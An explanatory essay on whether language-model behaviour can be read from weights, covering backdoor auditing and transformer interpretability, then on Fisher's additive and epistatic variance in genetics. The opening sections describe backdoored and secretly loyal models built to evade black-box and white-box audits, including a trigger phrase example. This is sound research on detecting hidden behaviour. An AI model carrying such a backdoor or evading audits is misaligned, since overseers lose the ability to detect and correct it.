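# How much of a language model's behaviour can be read from its weights, and how much depends on context

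## What does it mean to read a model's behaviour from its weights?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its designers write only a small part of the program by hand. The rest is numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts. They stay the same once training ends. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the model computes with these weights. Most of its methods run the model on example texts and record what happens inside. A smaller body of work reads the weights without running the model, an approach that particularly appeals to people who check models for hidden behaviour.

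### The auditor's problem

An auditor here is someone who receives a finished model and must decide whether it behaves badly under some condition they haven't been told about. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small worked example. An attacker takes a model that answers questions about capital cities and trains it further on poisoned data. When a question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the training answer agrees with whatever capital the user has suggested, right or wrong. Otherwise, the training answer is correct. This produces a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models handle text), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. An auditor who tried every four-token string would face about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates,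 and would first have to know the trigger's length.

Ordinary testing is little help because it can miss behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on a held-out sample of applications. The check measures accuracy on typical applicants, but not how the classifier handles inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

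Asking a language model directly does not work much better. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician under narrow conditions. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions. They then tried five prompting techniques, with 30 completions for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. An auditor who did not know whom the model favoured found nothing, even when told the activating condition. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

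An auditor who looks inside the model while it runs still needs to find the right input. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, call activation-based tools "reactive" because they describe what a model computes on a given input. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a text, whereas the weights are there beforehand. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and let an AI agent investigate them. Three of the agent's tools decoded activations from 50 generic prompts. Two of them gave little benefit on any type of model, while the third, which uses another trained model to describe the activations in plain language, beat plain chatting on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Tools that generated many varied prompts did best, with a success rate of 58.0% against 35.5% for plain chatting.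 This comparison does not establish that the choice of prompts caused the difference, since the agent also made poor use of evidence its tools found.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger to detect a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, though far less than the trigger itself. The test collection must therefore still contain the trigger or something close to it in meaning.

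### The weights lack no information

Reading the weights looks attractive because the trigger's effect has to be in there somewhere. Once the weights W and the input x are given, the model's output distribution follows:

p(next token | x) = f(W, x)

Here f is the architecture, a known sequence of matrix multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions. The input x is everything in the model's context, including system instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. If a model misbehaves after the string "Quartz ledger:", it does so because of its weights W, which also determine what it would output after every other string.

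Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program binary and the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes working from weights alone as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. But someone can have all of a program without knowing what it does. So when static analysis misses a behaviour that depends on context, the behaviour is still in the weights, and the analyst has failed to extract it without inputs.

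A network's weights can determine a behaviour that is infeasible to find from the weights alone. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows this for feedforward networks, which are simpler than language models. In the networks studied, the first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input. A dishonest trainer can generate that matrix together with a secret vector z, such that adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Someone with unlimited computing time could recover z from the weights by exhaustive search. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without z can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close together.

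In this result, the tampered weights follow almost the same statistical distribution as honestly trained ones, so even a reader with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell whether the trainer had cheated. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such colliding inputs, but a cheating trainer knows one of them. The weights therefore contain all of the behaviour, but they may contain almost no trace of who planted it or who knows about it.

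Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker version for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which only efficient examiners fail to find the backdoor. They also drew a distinction that auditors still use between black-box undetectability, where the examiner can only query the model, and white-box undetectability, where the examiner has a complete description of it. The white-box proofs in both papers assume that the trainer controls the random numbers used to produce the weights. Khilar points out that an attacker who has to install a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned text has less freedom. The theorems rule out a general guarantee from static analysis, but they are a poor guide to what it will find in a typical language model.

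### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, and the description that follows is the one Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each block of the model adds to it twice:

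x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since each layer affects later layers only by adding to a shared stream, an analyst can multiply the matrices between two distant units to get a virtual weight, the strength of their direct connection.

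Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each has two halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from there and in what form. For one head, the output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, M is the OV matrix, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The QK circuit computes that share by combining xᵢ and xⱼ through a second fixed matrix and applying softmax over all the available positions. Both matrices are part of the weights. The attention pattern A is not, and comes into existence only when there is a prompt. An analyst can inspect M in advance and see what the head would copy. Whether it will copy anything from a particular place depends on the rest of the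 text.

### Features, and the tools for finding and testing them

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model's behaviour neuron by neuron. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent something recognisable and are active on few inputs. If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present at strengths s₁ and s₂, they contribute s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ to the activation.

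Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five synthetic features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it began to store additional features in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look faintly active. It also creates interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because features share too few dimensions and are irrelevant or harmful to behaviour.

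A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each of a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. A penalty during training keeps most features switched off. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They showed that when transcoders replace MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and a dot product of two vectors, which is the same for every prompt.

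Tests of such explanations usually intervene on the model. Ablation means removing or replacing an internal part to see how the output changes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses ablation to test explanations of when single weights matter. Deleting a weight should hurt performance on the inputs specified by the explanation and leave performance on other inputs unchanged. Activation patching measures a part's causal effect by replacing its activation with its value from another input.

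Either way, the finding is established only for the inputs that someone tested. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a patching experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to fire. The experiment would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without it. This limitation is the main argument for descriptions that do not depend on the input.

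### Three grades of analysis

Methods can be sorted into three grades by how much information they use besides the weights. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used all three on the same models, a small 18-layer transformer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the grades can be compared on a single connection. In the table, *s* is an earlier feature, *t* is a later one, *V* is the virtual weight between them, *a* is an activation, and *E* is an average over a corpus.

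| Grade | What the analyst may use | Strength of the direct connection from s to t |
|---|---|---|
| Input-free (static) analysis | The weights alone: no forward pass, no data | V |
| Data-informed weight analysis | The weights, plus statistics from running the model on a corpus | V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ] |
| Per-prompt analysis | Everything the model computes on one particular input | V × aₛ on that prompt |

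A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. The correction in the middle row scales a connection according to how active s tends to be when t is active. This removes many spurious connections, because a large V drops to zero if the two features never fire together in the corpus. It also removes connections between features that fire together only after a trigger, if the trigger is absent from the corpus. Per-prompt analysis can detect such a connection when both features fire on the prompt being analysed, and it can add the contributions that attention carried from other positions. Ameisen and colleagues do this by freezing the attention pattern at its values on that prompt, so their method doesn't explain the pattern itself.

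The table makes the boundaries look cleaner than they are. V is a fixed number, but the features it connects came from a transcoder trained on activations from a corpus. The analysis is therefore input-free only once the transcoder exists, and the transcoder may have no feature for something its training text never contained. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but it does run the trusted base model from which the suspect came, and it needs a handful of clean fine-tuned models for comparison. Both kinds of work are much closer to static analysis than to ordinary testing, but neither relies only on the weights of the model being examined.

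Per-prompt analysis can change the conclusions of a static analysis of the weights, as well as make them more precise. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which derives descriptions of features from weights, warns that weight-based analysis can mislead when used alone, because many features depend on context.

### What an audit might want

"Reading behaviour from weights" can mean at least three different achievements, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

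An auditor might want to predict a model's outputs from its weights. Kabra and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to take in the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters and work out what they would output. When the language model had to compute a whole MLP layer in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring the MLP weights. When ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and chained the pieces together, accuracy on unseen networks reached 99%. The language model could read the weights well enough but had trouble composing the operations. Each prediction was for a given input sequence, however, so this method is a slow way of running the network, and an auditor who does not know the trigger would still have to search for it.

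A second aim is to describe the mechanism briefly enough for a person to hold in mind. Being able to predict a model exactly is not enough for this. For transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the weights out into tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, which left nothing about the algorithm unexplained. But one such table has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where a person can look up anything but cannot take in the whole. A model that predicts less accurately can still help explain the mechanism. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer transformer matched the transformer's top next-token choice on only half of a set of test prompts, yet it supported accounts of the mechanism that held up when they intervened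 on the original model.

Or the auditor may only want to flag that something is hidden, perhaps with a clue to what it is, which is a much less demanding goal. Khilar's statistic, tested mostly on a 360-million-parameter model, returns "ledger" as its top candidate for the example above. But restoring every weight the statistic had examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The method had found a correlate of the trigger, but the mechanism that implements the behaviour was in other weights or was duplicated there.

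Training a network to predict a model's outputs does not necessarily help it flag backdoored models either. Kabra and colleagues' backdoor detector ranked a backdoored model above a clean one 73% of the time when they started from the network they had trained to simulate outputs, and 81% of the time when they trained it from scratch.

Flagging partly makes up for its shallowness by giving the auditor a suspicious token to test. A few runs of the model with "ledger" in various phrases would soon confirm or dismiss the suspicion. If an audit flags nothing, the auditor has no such lead and cannot tell whether the model is clean or the method failed.

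## How do geneticists separate additive effects from interactions?

Reading a model one connection at a time works best when each part contributes about the same amount whatever the other parts are doing. Geneticists face a similar problem, since a gene's effect on height or disease can depend on which other genes a person carries. Since 1918 they have handled this by dividing the variance in a trait into additive and interaction shares. The method transfers easily to neural networks, but its results are easy to misread, because the additive share can rise from under a fifth to nearly all of the total while the mechanism stays the same.

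### Fisher's partition of variance

Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, set out to show that many discrete hereditary factors could together produce a smoothly varying trait such as height. He measured the spread of a trait by its mean squared deviation from the average, which he named the variance. The variances from independent causes add, so two causes that would separately produce standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ together produce a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). An analyst can therefore attribute a definite fraction of the total variance to each cause.

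People carry two copies of most genes. If a gene has two versions, or alleles, a person can have two copies of one, one of each, or two copies of the other. Fisher gave these three genotypes the trait values a, d and −a. When d is zero, each extra copy of an allele changes the trait by the same amount. When d is not zero, the two copies interact, which geneticists call dominance. Fisher fitted a straight line to the three values by least squares, weighting each genotype by its frequency in the population. The variance along the line is the additive part, and the scatter around it is the dominance part.

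Two sites in the genome give nine genotypes, and the sum of the two sites' separate contributions need not reproduce all nine trait values. Fisher called the discrepancy "epistacy", and geneticists now say epistasis. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, write the total genetic variance as

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

for the additive, dominance and epistatic (interaction) parts. These three are not on an equal footing. V_A is as much of the variance as any sum of single-allele effects can account for, and V_D and V_I divide what remains.

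Fisher could estimate some of this without identifying any genes, by comparing relatives. Under random mating and without epistasis, the covariance between parent and child is half the additive variance (½V_A), while the covariance between full siblings also includes a quarter of the dominance variance (½V_A + ¼V_D). Four times the difference is therefore the dominance variance. A method that works without knowledge of the genes is unlikely to reveal much about how they act. For example, a gene may be essential for growth but contribute nothing to the variance in height because everyone carries the same version. Fisher also warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation", which in his view blurred the difference between an individual and a population.

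### The average effect of a gene

The slope of Fisher's line is the average effect of swapping one allele for the other. The obvious way to find the effect of a swap is to make it and see what happens to the trait, but the result can depend on the rest of the genome. Lee, Vattikuti and Chow (2015), in *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits*, count roughly 10 million sites where both alleles are reasonably common in humans. With three genotypes per site, that makes 3 to the power of 10 million possible genomes, far too many to test. Geneticists therefore settle for a weighted average:

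α = Σₖ wₖΔₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here Δₖ is the effect of the swap in genetic background k, and wₖ is the weight on that background. Fisher's weights make α equal to the site's coefficient in a regression of the trait on all sites at once. If the sites are independent and mating is random, each weight is the frequency of that background. Least squares is also the only fit for which the additive variance and the remaining variance add up to the total, with no covariance term.

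A regression coefficient is not necessarily a causal effect. Fisher distinguished the average excess, which is the difference in the trait between carriers of the two alleles, from the average effect. Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, argue that he thought of the average effect as the result of an experiment, the change in the trait that would follow if someone physically replaced one allele with the other. Carriers might differ from non-carriers for other reasons, so the average excess may not be caused by the allele itself.

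Even with a perfect experiment, the average depends on how the experimenter weights the backgrounds. In an example from Lee and Chow, 40 individuals have two copies of allele A₁, 40 have one A₁ and one A₂, and 20 have two copies of A₂. Changing an A₁ to an A₂ raises the trait by 3 units in someone with two A₁ copies and lowers it by 2 in someone with one. An experimenter who picked A₁ copies at random would find an average change of 1.33, since two-thirds of them belong to people with two. Fisher's regression gives 0.86. The averages differ because this population does not mate at random, and Fisher's weights preserve its pattern of pairing alleles. Under random mating the two averages agree, but even then no individual would change by the average amount.

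The average effect of a gene therefore depends on the population it is in. If the other alleles become rarer or more common, the average effect changes, even though swapping the allele still has the same effect in each background. For small changes in frequency, *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations* approximates the change in the average effect as proportional to the dominance and epistasis at the site, so the average effect stays constant if there is neither.

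### The same mechanism at different frequencies

A small example shows how much the variance partition can change. Suppose two independent sites each carry a variant with probability p, and each site has only one copy, so dominance cannot arise. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the variant is present at the corresponding site and 0 if it is absent. The trait is y = x₁x₂, which is 1 when both variants are present and 0 otherwise.

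The trait appears with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²). Someone with the variant at site 1 has the trait with probability p, because the variant at site 2 must also be there. Someone without it never has the trait. The average effect of each variant is therefore p, and the trait splits exactly into

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

The middle two terms are the additive contributions. Each has variance p² × p(1 − p), so together they contribute 2p³(1 − p). The last term is the interaction, with variance p²(1 − p)². The additive share of the total variance is therefore 2p/(1 + p).

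If the trait is instead 1 when exactly one variant is present, each variant raises the trait by 1 when the other is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present. Its average effect is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and the additive share is (1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

| Frequency p | "Both present": average effect | "Both present": additive share | "Exactly one present": average effect | "Exactly one present": additive share |
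|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.8 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | −0.8 | 78% |

When p is 0.9 and the trait requires both variants, the best additive formula predicts 0.99 for someone with both, 0.09 for someone with one, and −0.81 for someone with neither. The last prediction is far from the true value of 0, but only 1% of the population has neither variant, so it barely worsens the overall fit. When p is 0.1, only 1% of people have both variants. The formula predicts 0.19 for them instead of 1, and since they are the only people with the trait, it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

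Under the "exactly one" rule at p = 0.5, a study of either site alone would find no effect, although the two sites together completely determine the trait. A large additive share doesn't show which rule applies either, because a share of 78% could come from "exactly one" at p = 0.1 or from "both" at about p = 0.64.

Hill and colleagues worked out similar cases for organisms with two copies of each gene. In one model, the only departure from simple addition is the interaction between sites. The additive share is then 0 when both alleles are equally common and 88% when one has a frequency of 0.1. In another model, the trait requires at least one copy of the right allele at each of two sites, and the additive share is 57% when the alleles are equally common.

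Whether rare variants make variance look additive depends on the mechanism. In *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, Mackay and Moore (2014) describe a disease that requires two copies of a risk allele at each of two sites. They state that most of the variance will be additive if both alleles are rare, but Fisher's method gives the opposite answer. An extra risk allele matters only if the other three are already present, so if each risk allele has frequency p, its average effect is p³ and the additive share of the variance is 4p³/(1 + p + p² + p³). This is 0.4% at p = 0.1 and 27% at p = 0.5, the latter matching the figure that Hill and colleagues report for the mirror image of this model. Mackay and Moore are still right that epistatic variance depends on allele frequencies even though the way the genes act does not.

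### Statistical and functional epistasis

Geneticists use one word for two things here. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, credits the distinction to Cheverud and Routman, who in 1995 separated statistical epistasis from what they called physiological epistasis and others now call functional epistasis. Statistical epistasis is interaction as a share of variance in a population. Functional epistasis is interaction in the mechanism itself, and geneticists measure it from a chosen reference genotype. For two sites it is

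ε = (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

where the subscripts record which variants are present. This is the effect of one variant when the other is there, minus its effect when the other is not. In the example above ε is 1 for "both present" and −2 for "exactly one present", at every value of p. The population comes in only when one computes the variance, which for two independent sites with equal frequencies is V_I = ε²p²(1 − p)².

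The functional measure doesn't depend on frequencies, but its result depends on which genotype is used as the reference. *Survival of the Curviest* defines an individual-based measure as the sum of the effects of changing each site alone, divided by the effect of changing both. Under the "both present" rule, the measure is 0% when the reference has neither variant, because neither change does anything alone. It is 200% when the reference has both, because removing either variant destroys the whole trait, and so does removing both. The pattern reverses if either variant is enough to produce the trait, since removing one variant from a genotype with both then has no effect, while removing both eliminates the trait. Using real data from a cross, *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* found that changing the reference could alter the size of genetic effects and even their signs.

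Biochemists usually measure interactions relative to one normal version of a protein. The alternative is to average each interaction over every possible state of the other sites. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) show in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* that both calculations, and regression, are versions of a single linear transformation of the same measurements. Averaging gives a more general description, but it can cancel real interactions. For example, two sites might have an interaction of +1 when a third variant is present and −1 when it is absent, which averages to zero if the two cases get equal weight. Detecting that three-way interaction requires measuring all eight combinations.

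### Carrying the terms over to networks

Most of the vocabulary has a direct counterpart in a neural network.

| In genetics | In a network |
|---|---|
| Site in the genome | Component or feature |
| Which variant is at the site | Whether the component is present or ablated |
| Trait | A logit, or the loss (a measure of prediction error) |
| Environment | The prompt |
| Population | The chosen distribution of prompts and ablations |

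With these substitutions, the average effect of a component is the change in output from restoring it, averaged over the states of the other components and over prompts. Calculating it requires a distribution of prompts as well as the weights. Correcting a virtual weight for how often two features are active together, as Ameisen and colleagues did, is one way to include a population.

Whether two effects interact can also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Poelwijk and colleagues insist that an analyst must first define what it would mean for effects to be independent. Suppose two tokens start with equal logits, and two features each add 2 to the difference in favour of the same token. On the logit scale, the features don't interact. But if those tokens are the only options, the probability of the favoured token rises from 50% to 88% with one feature and to 98% with both. The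 separate gains add up to 76 percentage points, but the joint gain is only 48. An analyst working with probabilities would report an interaction, though it arises only because the probability is approaching its ceiling of 100%.

In a language model, interactions among components correspond to gene-by-gene interactions, and interactions between components and the prompt correspond to gene-by-environment interactions. *The genetics of infectious disease susceptibility* (Hall and Ebert, 2013) describes a mosquito study in which certain immune genes explained resistance only to particular strains of the malaria parasite. Such a gene's effect can depend on the strain even if the gene doesn't interact with any other gene. Similarly, a model's components could combine additively on every prompt even if the size of each contribution varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

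Averages over prompts can then hide a component's effect almost completely. Suppose a component raises a logit by a fixed amount only if the prompt contains a trigger. One prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the researcher ablates the component on half of all runs. This is the "both present" rule with unequal frequencies. Among triggered prompts, the component accounts for all the variance in the logit. Across all prompts, its own average effect accounts for only 0.05%, and the rest divides about equally between the average effect of the trigger and the interaction of the component with the trigger.

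The two kinds of interaction can also occur together. Hall and Ebert cite a study of flour beetles in which epistasis explained variation in survival only among beetles exposed to a parasite. A backdoor could show a similar pattern. If one component detects the trigger and another produces the bad output, ablating them in combination reveals an interaction only on triggered prompts.

### Where the correspondence breaks

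Geneticists mostly work with the genotypes they find in a population, so they have to rule out other differences between carriers and non-carriers. Lee and colleagues point out that families offer a natural experiment, since a parent with two different alleles passes one on at random. With a network, researchers can intervene exactly, by running the same prompt twice and changing only one component. This makes causal effects much easier to measure, but a hundred components still have about 10³⁰ combinations of present and ablated, so researchers have to sample.

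An ablated component is also less well defined than an alternative allele. A researcher might set the component's output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a different prompt, and each choice gives a different reference state. Some of these choices may put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and the measured interaction could then partly reflect damage from the ablation.

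The more serious difference is that a network has no natural frequencies. In ordinary use every component is present, so p is 1 and there is no variance from ablation to divide. Any additive share depends on the ablation distribution the researcher chooses. If two components are both necessary for a behaviour, ablating each on 10% of runs gives an additive share of 95%, while ablating each on 90% of runs gives 18%. Experimental geneticists face a milder form of this problem. Hall and Ebert note that crossing two inbred lines brings allele frequencies to about 0.5 even when the alleles were rare in the wild, which makes epistasis easier to find. A measured share for a network means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation distribution, and preferably tries more than one.

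Lee and colleagues explain that parents pass on individual alleles and sexual reproduction breaks up most combinations, so additive variance accounts for most of the resemblance between relatives. This gives geneticists a reason to single it out, but the reason doesn't apply to networks, whose components aren't inherited. In a network, the additive share measures only how well a sum of single-component effects predicts the output under the chosen distribution. That is useful to know, but it is not a reason to treat additive effects as the real mechanism.

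Finally, researchers can change what counts as a component. Even in genetics, where the sites are physical places on a chromosome, the result depends on how genotypes are coded as numbers. In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) replaced the usual count of alleles (0, 1 or 2) with a code that treats one copy and two copies alike (0, 2 or 2). They fitted this dominance term first, letting it explain as much variance as it could. For a purely additive trait with equally common alleles, their formula assigns two-thirds of the variance to dominance.

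An analyst has much more freedom to choose variables in a network, because they can describe the same activations in terms of neurons, attention heads or learned features. At p = 0.5, the "exactly one present" rule is pure interaction in terms of the original two sites. But if the analyst replaces one of the sites with a new variable that is 1 when the two sites differ, that variable equals the trait, and the trait's additive share is 100%. A sparse autoencoder might learn such a feature, and the feature's effect on the output would then look simple. The network would still have to compute the feature from both inputs, so the interaction would now be in the conditions that activate it.

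## Why is the importance of gene interactions still disputed?

Geneticists on both sides accept Fisher's mathematics, and few doubt that genes interact inside cells. They disagree about what to conclude from the finding that, for many traits, the additive part of the genetic variance is the largest. Some take this as a good reason to leave interactions out of their models. Others reply that the method would give much the same result however the genes acted. Researchers face the same choice between interpretations when a sum of separate component effects predicts a language model's output well.

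### The evidence for additivity

Hill and colleagues reviewed estimates from livestock, crops, laboratory animals and humans, and concluded that additive variance usually accounts for more than half of the genetic variance and often for nearly all of it. Much of the evidence is indirect. For many traits, the narrow-sense heritability, which is the fraction of total variance that is additive, is about one-half. Dominance, every kind of epistasis and the environment together account for the other half. For bristle number in fruit flies, the correlation between segments of the same fly's abdomen gives an estimate of the total genetic variance, and about 80% of that is additive.

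Twins provide a more direct test. Identical twins share every genetic effect, including interactions, whereas fraternal twins share half of the additive variance and at most a quarter of the variance from interactions. If interactions matter, identical twins should correlate more than twice as strongly as fraternal twins. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, Hill and colleagues found average correlations of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of exactly two. In 2015 Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications covering almost 18,000 traits and more than 14.5 million twin pairs. *Missing compared to what?* reports that Polderman and colleagues attributed the resemblance between twins entirely to additive variation.

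The two-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shared home pushes the ratio below two and interactions push it above, so the two effects could cancel out. Hill and colleagues consider an exact cancellation possible but unlikely. They also acknowledge that a twin study yields only two correlations, too few to estimate three or more sources of variance without further assumptions. Polderman and colleagues estimated that the shared environment accounts for 17% of the variance on average, but their model assumes there are no interactions.

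### Why the variance comes out additive

A large additive share could mean that genes rarely interact, but it could also come from allele frequencies, an explanation that Hill and colleagues worked out in detail. For example, suppose a trait depends on many separate pairs of sites, and each pair matters only when both variants are present. In half of the pairs the variants have a frequency of 0.1, and in the other half 0.9. The variances from separate pairs add up, so one pair of each kind is enough to calculate the additive share for the whole trait.

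| Frequency p | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Total variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 0.0099 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 0.1539 | 95% |
| Both pooled | 0.1476 | 0.0162 | 0.1638 | 90% |

Each variant in this trait has an effect only with its partner, yet 90% of the variance is additive. The variance from pairs at a frequency of 0.1 comes mostly from interaction, but it is too small to affect the total much. Hill and colleagues likewise found that, in a wide range of models, the frequencies that make the additive share small also tend to make the total variance small.

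In real populations, many variants are either rare or nearly universal. Theory predicts that, without selection, the number of variants at frequency p is roughly proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], a U-shaped curve with most variants near the two ends. When a variant is rare, nearly all the genetic differences at that site are between people with no copies and people with one, so a straight line through those two groups captures almost all the variation. The table gives the additive shares that Hill and colleagues calculated for several mechanisms, with the U-shaped curve cut off as it would be in a population of 1,000.

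| Mechanism | All frequencies 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites that only interact | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| Trait needs the right allele at both of two sites | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Trait needs the right allele at either of two sites | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| Trait needs the right allele at any of 100 sites | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Interaction between dominance effects, from an experimental cross | 0% | 15% | 42% |

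The last two rows show that extreme frequencies do not guarantee a large additive share. Hill and colleagues dismiss the 100-site mechanism because siblings would barely resemble each other if traits worked that way. They chose the last example because it is extreme, and they suspect that the original experiment overestimated the interaction.

If frequencies are the explanation, crosses between inbred lines should have more non-additive variance than ordinary populations. In maize, the additive share of combined additive and dominance variance averaged 57% in naturally pollinated populations and 50% in second-generation crosses. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Hill and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they could neither accept nor reject the hypothesis for epistasis.

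James Crow drew a stronger conclusion in a 2010 paper whose title calls epistasis "unimportant in polygenic directional selection" (selection that pushes a trait influenced by many genes in one direction). The blog post *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011), which quotes Crow's abstract, summarizes the position as the view that strong interactions between individual genes do not prevent an additive analysis of variation and selection. Crow attributed the disagreement to the different viewpoints of developmental geneticists, who want to know how genes act and interact, and breeders. Hansen (2013) describes Crow's view of selection as the general consensus in quantitative genetics, but objects that systematic patterns of functional epistasis do affect how a population responds to selection.

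### What the analyst fits first

Huang and Mackay dispute the inference from variance to mechanism. They first showed that a dominance term could capture most of the variance at a single additive site if it was fitted first. To test whether this also happens with many genes, they simulated 5,000 people with 1,000 sites, under an additive, a dominant or a pairwise-interaction mechanism, and analysed each trait with a coding designed for each mechanism. Every coding captured a large part of the genetic variance, almost always more than 40%, even when it didn't match the trait's mechanism. The interaction coding did so for additive traits even though the sites had been paired at random.

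Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise with the heights of 5,497 people. They assumed without evidence that the rarer allele at each site was recessive, and again paired sites at random. The dominance and interaction codings each explained a substantial fraction of the variance in height, with higher point estimates than the additive coding. If a large additive share implied that interactions are unimportant, these results would imply that additive gene action is unimportant. Huang and Mackay reject both inferences.

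Their own codings have no practical use, as they acknowledge. In the simulations, the additive coding also performed best on traits it did not match, probably because it requires no prior knowledge of which allele is dominant or which sites interact. That makes it a good default for prediction. It also means that the criticism only slightly weakens Hill and colleagues' main conclusion that interactions between genes are unlikely to produce much interaction *variance*. The criticism applies to those who treat the small interaction variance as evidence about how genes work.

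### How interactions could escape notice

A different objection is that the interaction variance may be larger than it seems. By about 2010, studies that scan the genome had found many variants associated with traits, but together these usually explained only a minority of the heritability estimated from relatives. Most geneticists assumed that undiscovered variants would explain the rest. Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) argued in *The mystery of missing heritability* that part of it might not exist. The estimates from relatives assume that genes do not interact. If genes do interact, the estimates are too high, and Zuk and colleagues call the excess phantom heritability.

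They model a trait limited by its scarcest input, like a chemical pathway that runs only as fast as its slowest step. In one example, the trait equals the lowest of four inputs. Each input is additive with a heritability of 50%, and siblings share half of the environmental variance. Identical twins then correlate at 62.4% and fraternal twins at 35.4%. Doubling the difference, the usual method, gives a heritability of 54.0%. The true additive heritability is 25.4%, so a study that had found every relevant variant would still appear to have explained only 47% of the heritability. The twin test from the Australian data would not detect the interaction, because the shared environment more than offsets its effect, leaving 62.4% below twice 35.4%.

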